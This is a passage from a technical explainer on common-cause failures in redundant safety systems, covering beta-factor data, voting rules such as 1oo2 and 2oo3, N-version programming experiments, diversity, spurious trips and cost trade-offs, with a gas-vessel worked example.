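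The simplest method divides 13 by 54, which gives 24%. It probably overstates beta for any one safety function, because the devices in an event did not always belong to the same function. The second method treats each event as a double failure, however many devices it affected. That gives 6 shared failures out of 47, or 13%, and probably understates beta. The third method uses the sizes of each event and of the group in which it happened, and gives 18%.

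The reviewers gave most weight to the third method, but the records did not show how the transmitters were grouped, so they assumed that every group had nine devices, the number in the largest event. If the groups had 18 devices, the same formula would give about 8%. The result also depends heavily on one event, in which nine transmitters had the wrong measuring principle.

The final values also include some judgement. The three methods gave 30%, 21% and 19% for pressure transmitters, but the recommended value for all process transmitters is 15%. For fire dampers, the methods gave 52%, 36% and 37%, but the reviewers chose 20%, partly because they thought the observed values were too high for general use. They also excluded 34 failures of an old type of flame detector at one installation, although they acknowledged that these could have counted as a common-cause failure. Including them would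 have raised the estimate for fire detectors.

Estimates also vary widely between sites. For shutdown valves, the group with the most data, the estimate ranged from 5% at one installation to 40% at another. Every recorded fire-damper failure at one installation was part of a common-cause event, while some installations had no such events for some types of equipment. Each group had only a handful of events, so part of this spread must be chance. The reviewers also pointed to differences in design, operating practice and environment, and noted that the same event generally did not recur at different facilities.

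They therefore wrote checklists for adjusting the average beta to a site. Each known cause has a weight based on the field data, and the user multiplies that weight by 0.1 for a defence with a proven strong effect, by 1 for an average defence and by 3 for no defence. In a worked example for shutdown valves, the adjustments reduce beta from the average of 12% to 9.5%. Unlike in Annex D, changing any one answer changes the result.

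The data also come from one country's industry, and they leave out logic solvers because the sites did not track them separately. They omit failures that shared a cause but were found in different test intervals. Notifications often gave no cause, so the reviewers had to rely on operating staff's memory or on similarities between the devices and how they failed.

Even so, the old values look too low. The highest sensor beta that Annex D allows is 10%, so a designer who answered "no" to all 37 questions would still get a lower figure than the study's average for transmitters. Hauge and colleagues also report that, in their experience, the choice of calculation method usually changes a reliability result by a few percent and sometimes by 30 to 40%, while failure data for the same equipment can differ by a factor of ten or more between sources.

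*Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021), the next edition of the handbook, adopted new betas based on the study. For level transmitters, it gives a beta of 10%, between the 6% of 2013 and the 15% that the study recommended. It also raised its estimate of the rate of dangerous undetected failures from 1.0 to 1.9 per million hours, based on a much larger set of facilities. Multiplying beta by this rate gives the rate of shared failures, which rose about threefold, from 0.06 to 0.19 per million hours.

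### Recalculating the gas-vessel example

With the old beta of 6%, the PFDavg of the 1oo2 pair rises from 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. With 15%, it rises to 6.8 × 10⁻⁴, about 26 times the value for independent channels. The vessel is then unprotected for about six hours in an average year, compared with 13 minutes if the channels were independent. The second transmitter is still worth having, because a single transmitter leaves the vessel unprotected for 38 hours. But it reduces missed demands by a factor of about 6.5, not the 170 predicted for independent channels. In general, redundancy under this model can't improve on a single channel by much more than a factor of 1/β.

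The 2oo3 group's probability of failure on demand rises from 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ with a beta of zero to 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ with a beta of 6% and 7.1 × 10⁻⁴ with a beta of 15%. Without shared failures, it misses three times as many demands as 1oo2, but at 15% it misses only about 5% more. At that level, shared failures cause nearly all the missed demands, and under the plain model they disable both arrangements equally.

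That near-equality depends on the assumption that a shared cause always disables every channel. In the field data, many events struck only some of the devices. If a cause disables two transmitters out of three, a 1oo3 group still works and a 2oo3 group does not. The PDS method therefore multiplies the shared term by a factor for each voting rule, written C(MooN):

PFDavg (2oo3) = (λτ)² + C(2oo3) × βλτ / 2

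The first term omits the small correction of 1 − β. In this method, β is the chance that a second channel fails from the same cause, given that one particular channel has failed. β₂ is the chance that a third also fails, given that two have. Rausand and Lundteigen report that the 2013 version of the method sets β₂ at 0.5.

The factors follow from counting pairs of channels. Let Q be λτ/2, the average chance that one channel has failed. The chance that a given pair fails from a shared cause is βQ. The third channel also fails in half of these cases, so the chance that only that pair fails is 0.5βQ. There are three pairs, which gives 1.5βQ for exactly two failures. The chance that all three channels fail together is 0.5βQ. A 2oo3 group cannot trip in any of these cases, so its total is 2βQ and its factor is 2.0. A 1oo3 group is lost only when all three fail, so its factor is 0.5. A 1oo2 group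 has only one pair, so its factor is 1.

The table shows the results for the gas-vessel sensors, with the standard beta-factor formulas as the "plain model".

| Rule | Independent channels | Plain model, beta 6% | Plain model, beta 15% | PDS, beta 6% | PDS, beta 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | 4.4 × 10⁻³ |
| 1oo2 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
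| 1oo3 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2oo3 | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁻³ |
| 2oo4 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.2 × 10⁻⁴ |

With the PDS factors, 2oo3 misses about twice as many demands as 1oo2. At a beta of 15%, it also moves from the SIL 3 band to the SIL 2 band, even without counting the logic solver and the valves.

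The factor of 2.0 depends on β₂, which comes from expert judgement. If a shared cause always disabled all three channels, β₂ would be 1 and the factor would be 1, as in the plain model. If it never disabled more than two, the factor would be 3. IEC 61508 has included a similar table of factors with slightly different values since 2010, according to Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using PDS method*.

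The standard also offers an alternative model that treats shared causes as shocks, which arrive at random and disable each channel with a fixed probability. In an example from Rausand and Lundteigen, a shock has a 20% chance of disabling each of three channels. All three fail in 0.8% of shocks, but at least two fail in 10.4%, so shocks defeat a 2oo3 group 13 times as often as a 1oo3 group. How often shocks occur is hard to estimate because nobody records the ones that disable no channels.

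### Why extra channels soon stop helping

If channels fail independently, going from 1oo2 to 1oo3 divides missed demands by about 150. Under the plain model with a beta of 15%, the same step reduces them by about 3%, because the third transmitter lowers only the chance that all channels fail independently, which was already small.

The PDS factors give extra channels more credit, since a shared cause is less likely to disable all of them when there are more. For rules that need only one vote, the factor is 1.0 with two channels, 0.5 with three, 0.3 with four, 0.2 with five and 0.15 with six. Six transmitters therefore miss about a seventh as many demands as two. Halving beta in a 1oo2 pair would reduce missed demands about as much as adding a third transmitter, without adding another source of false votes. Testing twice as often would also roughly halve the shared term if the tests can reveal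 the shared fault, but a test against the faulty gauge that caused the miscalibration would not reveal it.

Shared failures have the opposite effect on a 2oo2 pair, which can no longer trip if either transmitter fails to detect the hazard. If both fail together, the pair is disabled for one period instead of two, so with a beta of 15% its PFDavg falls slightly, from 8.8 × 10⁻³ to 8.1 × 10⁻³. That is still nearly twice the PFDavg of a single transmitter.

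Shared causes also produce false votes, as when a calibration error makes both transmitters read too high. Hauge and colleagues did not estimate a beta for false votes. Each transmitter in the example votes falsely once in 57 years, so if the same fractions apply, a shared false vote would trip a 2oo2 pair about once in 950 years with a beta of 6% and about once in 380 years with a beta of 15%. The formula that assumes independent failures gave about once in 600,000 years. Requiring two votes still prevents most false trips, because the 1oo2 pair trips falsely about once in 29 years.

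## Do channels built by different people or methods fail independently?

Adding identical transmitters does little to protect against failures with a shared cause, so engineers also try to make the channels differ, which they call diversity. A plant can buy its transmitters from different manufacturers, use sensors that work on different physical principles, or have separate teams write the software for each channel.

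Channels developed independently do not necessarily fail independently. Two channels fail independently if knowing that one has failed does not change the chance that the other has. Teams that have no influence on each other can still find the same part of a task difficult and get it wrong. Field records of sensors contain too few shared failures to measure this effect well. Software gives better evidence, because researchers can set many people the same task and run the resulting programs on a million test cases.

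### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Identical copies of a program make the same mistake on the same input, so voting among them cannot catch it. From the late 1970s, some computer scientists therefore promoted N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program from the same specification and the system uses the majority answer. Swedish State Railways used a two-program variant for signalling around Gothenburg and turned the lights red whenever the programs disagreed. Some advocates thought that with voting, each version would need less testing.

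*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students wrote 27 versions, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program reads radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. It produces 241 true-or-false results for each input, and a single wrong result counted as a failure.

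Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each version, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a separate program that had already gone through several million tests.

Six of the versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. This happened on 1,255, about 100 standard deviations above the prediction. Three or more failed together on 704 inputs, when the expected number under independence was less than one.

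Knight and Leveson's counts are detailed enough to work out how an average pair or trio of these programs would have performed:

| Arrangement | Failures per million inputs | If versions failed independently |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 702 | 702 |
| 1oo2 (lost when both versions fail) | 13 | 0.4 |
| 2oo3 (lost when at least two fail) | 37 | 1.1 |

Redundancy helped a great deal, but both arrangements failed more than 30 times as often as independence predicts. When one version failed, another picked at random also failed about 2% of the time. That would be a low beta factor for sensors, but these programs failed so rarely that even this small overlap caused more joint failures than chance would. Reliability also varied widely around these averages. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that some of the possible trios were considerably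 less reliable than some single versions.

The shared failures did not come from students copying their classmates. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, also failed on all 323. About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs, and every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved both universities. In one case, programmers working separately had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. They remembered that the angle between the points can be zero but forgot that it can also be 180 degrees, even though the specification was clear.

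### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students rejected the result. They objected that Knight and Leveson had imposed no development standards, had tested too little, and had chosen a problem too small to allow different solutions. They cited their own experiment, in which six teams followed a stricter process. Those teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these faults was identical.

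In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that counting identical faults does not measure independence. A voter compares outputs, and in their experiment, faults in unrelated parts of two programs often made both fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson found no sign that the UCLA group had tested for independence. They also argue that UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed the algorithms in such detail that the six programs had nearly the same design.

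A later experiment led by NASA is relevant to the complaint about method because it used a process close to UCLA's, and John Kelly, one of the critics, took part. Four universities wrote 20 programs and ran them on 921,000 inputs. The group described the work in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* and, according to Knight and Leveson, also rejected the assumption that versions fail independently. A single version failed on 0.6% of inputs and a group of three on 0.02%.

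The critics had a better point about what counts as a failure. If two of three programs give different wrong answers, the voter can at least detect the disagreement. Knight and Leveson reply that a system that produces no answer has still failed. That is true of flight controls, which must keep working, but a shutdown system has a safe state. It can trip on any disagreement, as the Gothenburg signals did, and accept more spurious trips.

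Both experiments used students and small programs, and Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence failed for the problem they had chosen. In 2005, Cai, Lyu and Vouk still called the correlation between faults a debatable topic in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*. Lyu had been one of the original critics. The cost of writing several versions, another old objection, has fallen, but that does not make their failures more independent. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with many versions again now that language models write code cheaply.

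### Why separate work does not give separate failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain how programs can fail together even when the teams that write them have no contact. They consider all the programs that competent teams might write for a given specification. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x) (theta), is the share of those programs that fail on it.

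Now pick two programs at random. On one particular input they do fail independently, so the chance that both fail is θ(x) squared. But nobody knows which input will come next, so the chance has to be averaged over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance:

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is what we would expect if the programs failed independently. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Any variation in difficulty therefore makes the programs fail together more often than if they were independent, however rarely each fails alone.

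Suppose two teams write the trip software for two channels on the gas vessel, and either channel can trip the plant. In 99 out of 100 demands the pressure rises steadily, and every program detects the danger. In the other one the pressure surges and dips, and a fifth of all programs fail to detect the danger. A program's average chance of failure is therefore 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.002. If the two programs failed independently, both would fail on 0.002² of demands, or one in 250,000. But both can fail only on the difficult demands, where the chance that both do is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. They therefore fail together on 0.01 × 0.04 of all demands, which is 0.0004, or one in 2,500. This is 100 times the rate expected under independence, and the difference between the two rates, 0.000396, is the variance of θ.

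This is because the first program fails only on difficult demands. Once it has failed, the demand must be a difficult one, so the second program's chance of failing rises from 0.2% to 20%.

Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how this affects majority voting. They had no data on difficulty, so they assumed a distribution in which an average program fails on about two inputs in 10,000 and 10% of programs fail on the hardest inputs. Five versions would be enough to bring the failure probability of the vote below one in a billion if failures were independent, but under their model it needs 17. If more than half of all programs fail on an input, adding versions even makes a wrong majority on that input more likely.

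The same mathematics applies to hardware. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) describes a 1987 model by Hughes in which operating conditions take the place of inputs. If one of two identical emergency pumps fails to start, the conditions are probably hard on pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail too. Littlewood also doubts that the beta factor stays constant as channels improve, because better maintenance and testing may remove mostly single failures, which would raise the fraction of failures that are shared. He found little hard evidence either way.

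Eckhardt and Lee's formula explains shared failures but rarely predicts them, because measuring θ would take many separately written programs for the same job. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that one cannot multiply the failure probabilities of two programs, say 0.001 each, to claim one in a million for the pair. The pair needs testing as a unit. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that even this testing is not feasible for extremely low failure rates.

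### When different methods do better than independence

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, the teams differ only by chance. Project managers can also force them to differ, for example by requiring different programming languages, algorithms or test methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to this case. Each method now has its own difficulty function, θ_A for method A and θ_B for method B, and the covariance of the two takes the place of the variance:

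P(both fail) = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the pair fails together less often than it would if the failures were independent.

In the gas-vessel example, suppose that each method has trouble with one demand in 100, and that a fifth of the programs written with it fail on those demands and none fail on the others. How often programs from the two methods fail together then depends on how many of the difficult demands the methods share.

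| Difficult demands that both methods share | Chance that both programs fail |
|---|---|
| All | 0.0004 |
| Half | 0.0002 |
| One in 100 | 0.000004 (the same as independence) |
| None | 0 |

If the methods share half of their difficult demands instead of all of them, joint failures fall only by half. To do as well as independence, the methods in this example can share no more than one difficult demand in 100. Independence is therefore hard to match, though it is possible to do better.

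Littlewood concludes that, other things being equal, two versions built by deliberately different methods do better than two built by the same method. But a second method that is much worse than the first can cancel the gain. He also warns that requiring different methods takes more central planning, which can give the versions new features in common.

### How industries credit diversity

The most direct way to make different cases difficult for different channels is functional diversity, in which the channels measure different things. One channel on the gas vessel might measure the pressure and another the flow of gas into the vessel, so an odd pressure signal would affect only the first. Aircraft similarly estimate speed or altitude with instruments based on different physical principles. The channels may still be designed from the same hazard analysis, and if that analysis overlooked a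 danger, all of them may fail to respond to it.

Regulators generally treat diversity as a reason for more confidence but seldom multiply the channels' failure probabilities because of it. Airbus put separately written software on its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft, but Littlewood and colleagues report that the aircraft's certification did not depend on it. Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which Boeing relied on to catch mistakes in the requirements. Both companies used more than one type of processor.

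In the process industries, the IEC 61508 checklist for estimating beta gives credit for diversity. The checklist covers hardware failures, and the standard assigns no probability to software mistakes.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects plants to identify, in a separate analysis, the points where one software fault could disable a digital reactor trip system, and to show that they have addressed them through diversity or other layers of defence. In 2021 the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, proposed deciding how much protection is necessary by assuming that the fault has disabled the whole safety system and calculating how much the risk of core damage rises. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures*, object that this deliberately pessimistic assumption understates the benefit of digital systems and can lead plants to pay for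 diversity that barely affects safety. They propose estimating the probability of each shared software failure instead. In February 2022 the Commission was discussing whether to allow alternatives based on such estimates.

One such method adapts the beta factor. In *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) start from Humphreys' checklist. The checklist's upper limit of about 30% makes little sense for channels that run identical software, so they let beta range from 0.1% to 99.9%. They also give more weight to diversity and to the ways people can introduce faults, and replace physical separation with a score for how similar the channels' inputs are.

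Their method also allows a channel to belong to several groups, each with its own beta. Suppose three channels share a maintenance procedure, with a beta of 5%, and two of them share a location, with a beta of 3%. Those two then share 8% of their failures with at least one other channel, and the third shares 5%. The shared location therefore counts against 2oo3 but not 1oo3. The scores rest on judgement because too few shared software failures have been recorded to estimate them.

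## How do engineers decide which voting scheme to use?

Engineers narrow the choice in steps. The required integrity level rules out arrangements that miss too many demands. A minimum fault tolerance rules out those with too little redundancy, and a limit on the spurious trip rate (STR) rules out those that stop the plant too often. If several arrangements remain, the owner can compare the cost of the accidents each would fail to prevent with the cost of its false trips.

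### How much protection the function must give

The risk assessment sets the total factor by which the plant must reduce a risk, and other protective layers can provide part of that reduction. Suppose the owner of the gas vessel needs to cut the risk of a burst by a factor of 1,500. The ordinary control system prevents some bursts by throttling the feed when the pressure rises. Derbyshire (2016), in *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2*, explains that a control system that does not follow the standard can count for a factor of ten at most. If it counts for the full ten, the safety function must provide the remaining factor of 150, which puts it in SIL 2 with a PFDavg of no more than 0.0067.

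That allowance covers the whole function. With the failure rates from Lundteigen's example and the 12% beta that Hauge and colleagues recommended for shutdown valves, the logic solver and the two valves account for 0.0022, which leaves 0.0044 for the transmitters. A single transmitter has a PFDavg of 0.00438, so it just fits.

If the assessment had called for SIL 3, no voting rule for the transmitters would have been enough, because the valves alone exceed the limit of 0.001. The owner would have had to test the valves more often, buy better ones or add another protective layer. Derbyshire reports that the standard has always advised owners to avoid SIL 4 functions where they reasonably can, and that the second edition adds guidance on how to do so.

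### The minimum fault tolerance

A single transmitter fits the allowance only if its failure rate is one per million hours. At 1.9 per million hours, the 2021 PDS handbook's rate for level transmitters, its PFDavg would be 0.0083 and the whole function would drop to SIL 1. Because doubts about failure data make PFDavg calculations uncertain, IEC 61511 also sets a minimum redundancy for the sensors, the logic and the final elements (Iddir, 2015).

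A chart from the instrument maker PR electronics lists the minimum hardware fault tolerance for each level. Its last column gives the smallest voting rules that meet that minimum.

| Integrity level | Type of demand | Minimum fault tolerance | Smallest rules that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Any | 0 | 1oo1 |
| SIL 2 | Low | 0 | 1oo1 |
| SIL 2 | High or continuous | 1 | 1oo2, 2oo3 |
| SIL 3 | Any | 1 | 1oo2, 2oo3 |
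| SIL 4 | Any | 2 | 1oo3, 2oo4 |

For the gas vessel, which needs SIL 2 and rarely sees a demand, the minimum is zero, so the rule doesn't protect against an optimistic failure rate. At SIL 3 it rules out a single transmitter and a 2oo2 pair but doesn't help engineers choose between 1oo2 and 2oo3.

These minimums match what IEC 61508 calls Route 2H, which relies on reliability data collected from users of the equipment. Derbyshire reports that the first edition of IEC 61511 had different requirements from IEC 61508, so designers claimed compliance with one standard or the other. The second edition removed the mismatch by adopting Route 2H.

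IEC 61508 also offers Route 1H, which bases the minimum on a device's safe failure fraction, the share of its failures that are either safe or detected by diagnostics. If diagnostics detect no dangerous failures, a transmitter with two false votes and one hidden dangerous failure per million hours has a safe failure fraction of 67%. At that fraction, PR electronics' chart limits a 1oo2 or 2oo3 group of complex devices, such as those with microprocessors, to SIL 2.

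The safe failure fraction counts false votes as safe failures, so it rises when a transmitter votes falsely more often. If the same transmitter voted falsely ten times per million hours instead of twice, its fraction would rise to 91%, and the same group could qualify for SIL 3, even though the transmitter would be no better at detecting danger.

### The limit on false trips

Before designing a safety system, engineers write a safety requirements specification, which sets out what each function must do. Clause 10.3.2 of IEC 61511-1 lists its contents, including the "maximum allowable spurious trip rate" for each safety-instrumented function. Ye writes that safety engineers often ignore this item because they associate spurious trips only with safe failures and concentrate on proving the integrity level.

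Other sources give false trips more weight. Lundteigen and Rausand report that OREDA, a database of equipment failures in the oil industry, classes false trips as critical failures because they stop production. ISO/TR 12489, a technical report on reliability in the petroleum industry, recommends that designers balance safety against production and confirm the balance by analysis.

Suppose the specification for the gas vessel allows the transmitters one false trip in 100 years. The table applies each requirement in turn. It uses a beta of 15% for the transmitters, the PDS factors for partial failures, and the same beta for false votes as for missed ones.

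| Rule | Risk-reduction factor of the whole function (150 needed) | Fault tolerance (0 needed) | False trips from the transmitters (at most one in 100 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 151 | 0 | One in 57 years |
| 1oo2 | 342 | 1 | One in 29 years |
| 2oo2 | 97 | 0 | One in 380 years |
| 2oo3 | 275 | 1 | One in 190 years |

Only 2oo3 meets all the requirements. The single transmitter and the 1oo2 pair protect well enough but trip falsely too often. The 2oo2 pair rarely trips falsely but misses too many demands. If the limit were one false trip in 50 years, the single transmitter would also pass and would be the cheapest choice.

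### When operators stop trusting the system

A limit on false trips protects production. According to Ye, it also protects people, because operators may bypass a function they no longer trust, and because they have more chances to make mistakes during the restart that follows every false trip.

One example of lost trust comes from the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people. Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, testified to the inquiry that managers had "inhibited" the general alarm. According to Reuters' *Key rig alarm disabled before blast* (2010), he said they did not want false alarms to wake people at three in the morning. WBUR's *Worker* (2010) adds that he thought a fully working system would probably have sounded an alarm before the explosion.

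Others disputed that the setting mattered. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Technician for Deepwater Horizon testifies that warning system disabled*, Transocean, the rig's owner, released statements from crew members who had heard alarms. gCaptain's *Critical Alarms* argues that inhibiting a detector only switched off its automatic actions, and that the staff on watch still received the alarm.

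The official investigation, published by the U.S. Coast Guard (2011), supports parts of both accounts. Based on the technician's testimony, it found that the crew routinely inhibited certain gas detectors so that false alarms would not wake people. It also found that several gas alarms did reach the bridge. Nobody there shut down the engines, though doing so might have prevented or delayed the explosions in the engine area. The gas detectors could not shut down the engines automatically, and the crew had no training or procedures for deciding when to shut them down by hand. The crew also had to sound the general alarm by hand, and did not do so after two detectors had gone off.

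The testimony is good evidence that false alarms can lead people to silence a safety device, but weak evidence that silencing the detectors led to deaths, because the warning reached people who could have acted on it. The crew had also bypassed an automatic shutdown that should have cut the electrical power when ventilation safeguards failed. The chief electrician had heard that it had been bypassed for five years and that the whole fleet did the same. The investigators do not connect that bypass with false trips, so it shows only that a crew can operate for years with a disabled shutdown.

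### The danger of restarting

Accident records show that start-ups are more dangerous than steady operation, although the figures people usually quote are old. A safety digest from the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) reports that process safety incidents happen five times more often during start-up than during normal operation. A footnote traces the figure to a 1995 guidebook, which took it from a 1992 list of large property losses.

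Chemical Processing's *Tame Your Transient Operations* reports that a typical refinery or petrochemical plant spends less than 10% of its time in transient operations, such as start-ups, shutdowns and emergencies, but that more than half of all process safety incidents happen then. If so, an hour of transient operation produces at least nine times as many incidents as an hour of steady running. The CSB digest cites this article as a 2010 study, but LNS Research's *Why 10% of Your Operations Cause 50% of Your Safety Incidents* traces the figure to a 1998 study of 500 incidents collected in 1996.

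The board's own cases give a smaller share. CSB (2005) reported that three (8%) of the 38 significant incidents it had investigated since 1998 happened during the start-up of continuous equipment. This count leaves out start-ups of other kinds of equipment. The three incidents killed 22 people and injured more than 170. The board also noted that operators run many automatic systems by hand during a start-up.

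None of these figures separates restarts after a false trip from other start-ups. *Risk of Chemical Accidents During Process Startup* (2021), an alert from the US Environmental Protection Agency, describes four serious accidents but links none of them to a false trip. Two followed planned maintenance. In a third, at Geismar, Louisiana, operators were switching to a spare heat exchanger when it ruptured, killing two people.

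The fourth case, at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, is closer to what might happen after an unplanned stop. The process shut down on 10 November 2014, for a reason not given in the alert, and a solid formed in the idle piping and blocked it. Staff spent several days finding and clearing the blockage, and during this work methyl mercaptan, a toxic gas, escaped into a building and killed four employees. A false trip could also leave material standing in pipes, but it could be less dangerous than a long maintenance outage because nobody has opened or altered the equipment. The evidence makes it plausible that restarting after a false trip is risky, but does not show how large the risk is.

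A false trip can also be dangerous. Lundteigen and Rausand give the examples of an airbag that inflates while someone is driving, and a valve that closes the outlet of a separator, the vessel that splits a well's output into oil, gas and water. The well may keep filling the separator after the outlet closes. They add that each shutdown and start-up stresses equipment.

### Comparing accidents with false trips

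If more than one voting rule meets the requirements, the owner can compare their expected costs:

Expected cost per year = D × PFDavg × A + STR × T

D is the number of demands per year, A is the cost of an accident and T is the cost of a false trip. The formula assumes that every missed demand causes an accident. Engineers still apply the integrity level first, partly because a cost comparison alone would let an owner accept more risk to lives in exchange for production.

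If the gas vessel has one demand in ten years, D is 0.1. The answer depends on how many transmitters a shared cause disables. The plain beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause disables all of them, while the PDS factors allow for one that disables only two of three.

| Measure | 1oo2 | 2oo3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents, plain model | One in 14,800 years | One in 14,000 years |
| Accidents, PDS factors | One in 14,700 years | One in 7,200 years |
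| False trips, plain model | One in 29 years | One in 380 years |
| False trips, PDS factors | One in 29 years | One in 190 years |

The 1oo2 pair causes fewer accidents and more false trips. It is the cheaper choice only if an accident costs enough to pay for the additional trips:

A / T > (STR of 1oo2 − STR of 2oo3) / (D × (PFDavg of 2oo3 − PFDavg of 1oo2))

In the plain model, the 1oo2 pair has 0.0324 more false trips and 0.0000037 fewer accidents a year, so it is worth choosing only if an accident costs more than about 8,800 false trips. With the PDS factors, it has 0.0298 more false trips and 0.000071 fewer accidents a year, and the threshold falls to about 420 false trips. If a false trip costs $100,000, the owner should prefer 1oo2 when an accident costs more than about $880 million under the plain model, or about $42 million with the PDS factors.

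The two thresholds differ by a factor of 20 because the models assume different probabilities that a shared cause which has disabled two transmitters also disables the third. That probability comes from expert judgement. An owner who expects an accident to cost $200 million would choose 2oo3 under one model and 1oo2 under the other, and no field data on the gas vessel could show which model is right.

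Other inputs have smaller or more predictable effects. The thresholds are inversely proportional to the demand rate, so with one demand in 100 years they rise to 88,000 and 4,200. Lundteigen and Rausand warn that the beta for false votes may differ from the beta for missed votes, since the causes may differ. For example, a stuck actuator can prevent a valve from closing but cannot make it close too early. But if the beta for false votes were 5% or 30% instead of 15%, the PDS threshold would move only to about 470 or 350, because most of the difference comes from the 1oo2 pair's false trips.

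The safety effects described above can change the answer more. Suppose a restart after a false trip has a probability h of causing an accident as bad as the one the function guards against. A false trip then costs T + hA instead of T. With the PDS factors, the 1oo2 pair is cheaper only if A is greater than 420 × (T + hA). If h is 1 in 420 or more, the pair is never cheaper, however costly the accident, because the additional restarts cause at least as many accidents as the pair prevents. In the plain model, the threshold is 1 in 8,800. The start-up statistics don't give h, because they compare hours of operation and do not count accidents per restart.

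Bypassing has a similar effect. With the PDS factors, the 1oo2 pair's advantage in PFDavg is equivalent to about six hours of protection a year. The pair would lose that advantage if its false trips led operators to bypass it for six hours a year more than they would bypass a 2oo3 group. In the plain model, about 20 extra minutes a year would be enough.

### Which rule is cheapest at each accident cost

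The same formula can compare more than two rules. With the PDS factors and at most three transmitters, the cheapest rule changes with the cost of an accident:

| Cost of an accident, in false trips | Cheapest rule |
|---|---|
| Below 4 | 3oo3 |
| 4 to 420 | 2oo3 |
| 420 to 500 | 1oo2 |
| Above 500 | 1oo3 |

When the cost of an accident is low relative to that of a false trip, 3oo3 is the cheapest scheme because it trips falsely only about once in 760 years. That is half as often as a 2oo2 pair, because when a shared cause makes two transmitters vote falsely, the third does so only half the time. A 2oo2 pair comes closest to being the cheapest when an accident costs about 4 times as much as a false trip, where it costs almost the same as 3oo3 and 2oo3. A single transmitter is never the cheapest, because 2oo3 has fewer accidents and fewer false trips. These figures leave out the cost of buying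 and maintaining the transmitters, which would favour smaller groups when accidents and trips are both cheap.

With a fourth transmitter and the same figures, 2oo4 is the cheapest rule when an accident costs as much as about 35 to 1,100 false trips. Rules that need three or four votes are cheaper below that range, and rules that need only one vote are cheaper above it. Compared with 1oo2, 2oo4 misses about 6% more demands but has about a fifth of the false trips. In the plain model, 2oo4 has both fewer missed demands and fewer false trips than 1oo2.

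In *Spurious activation and operational integrity evaluation of redundant safety instrumented systems* (2020), Qi, Kan and colleagues also identified arrangements that lower both the PFDavg and the spurious trip rate. They found that shared causes account for most false trips of sensors and logic solvers. In the gas-vessel example, shared causes produce nearly all of the 2oo3 group's false trips. Reducing the causes sensors share would therefore reduce both false trips and failures on demand, while changing the number of votes usually reduces one and increases the other.

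### The best number of votes in general

Economists and reliability theorists have studied the same trade-off without reference to particular equipment. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Qualitative properties of profit-making k-out-of-n systems*, considered a system that has identical, independent components and can be in either of two modes, each with a known frequency. For a shutdown system, the modes are danger and no danger. Components can fail in each mode, and the resulting system failures can have different costs. Sah and Stiglitz characterised the value of k, the number of components that must agree, that maximises average profit.

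A comparison of expected losses gives the best k for a shutdown system. Let q be the probability that there is danger when the system checks. Let m be the probability that a channel misses a danger, and f the probability that it votes falsely when there is none. If k of the n channels vote to trip, it is worth tripping when the expected loss from carrying on is at least as large as the expected loss from stopping:

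q × A × (1 − m)^k × m^(n−k) ≥ (1 − q) × T × f^k × (1 − f)^(n−k)

Each additional vote makes the left side of the inequality larger relative to the right, as long as channels are more likely to vote to trip when there is danger than when there isn't. So if tripping is worthwhile with two votes, it is also worthwhile with three. The best rule is to trip at k votes, where k is the smallest number for which the inequality holds.

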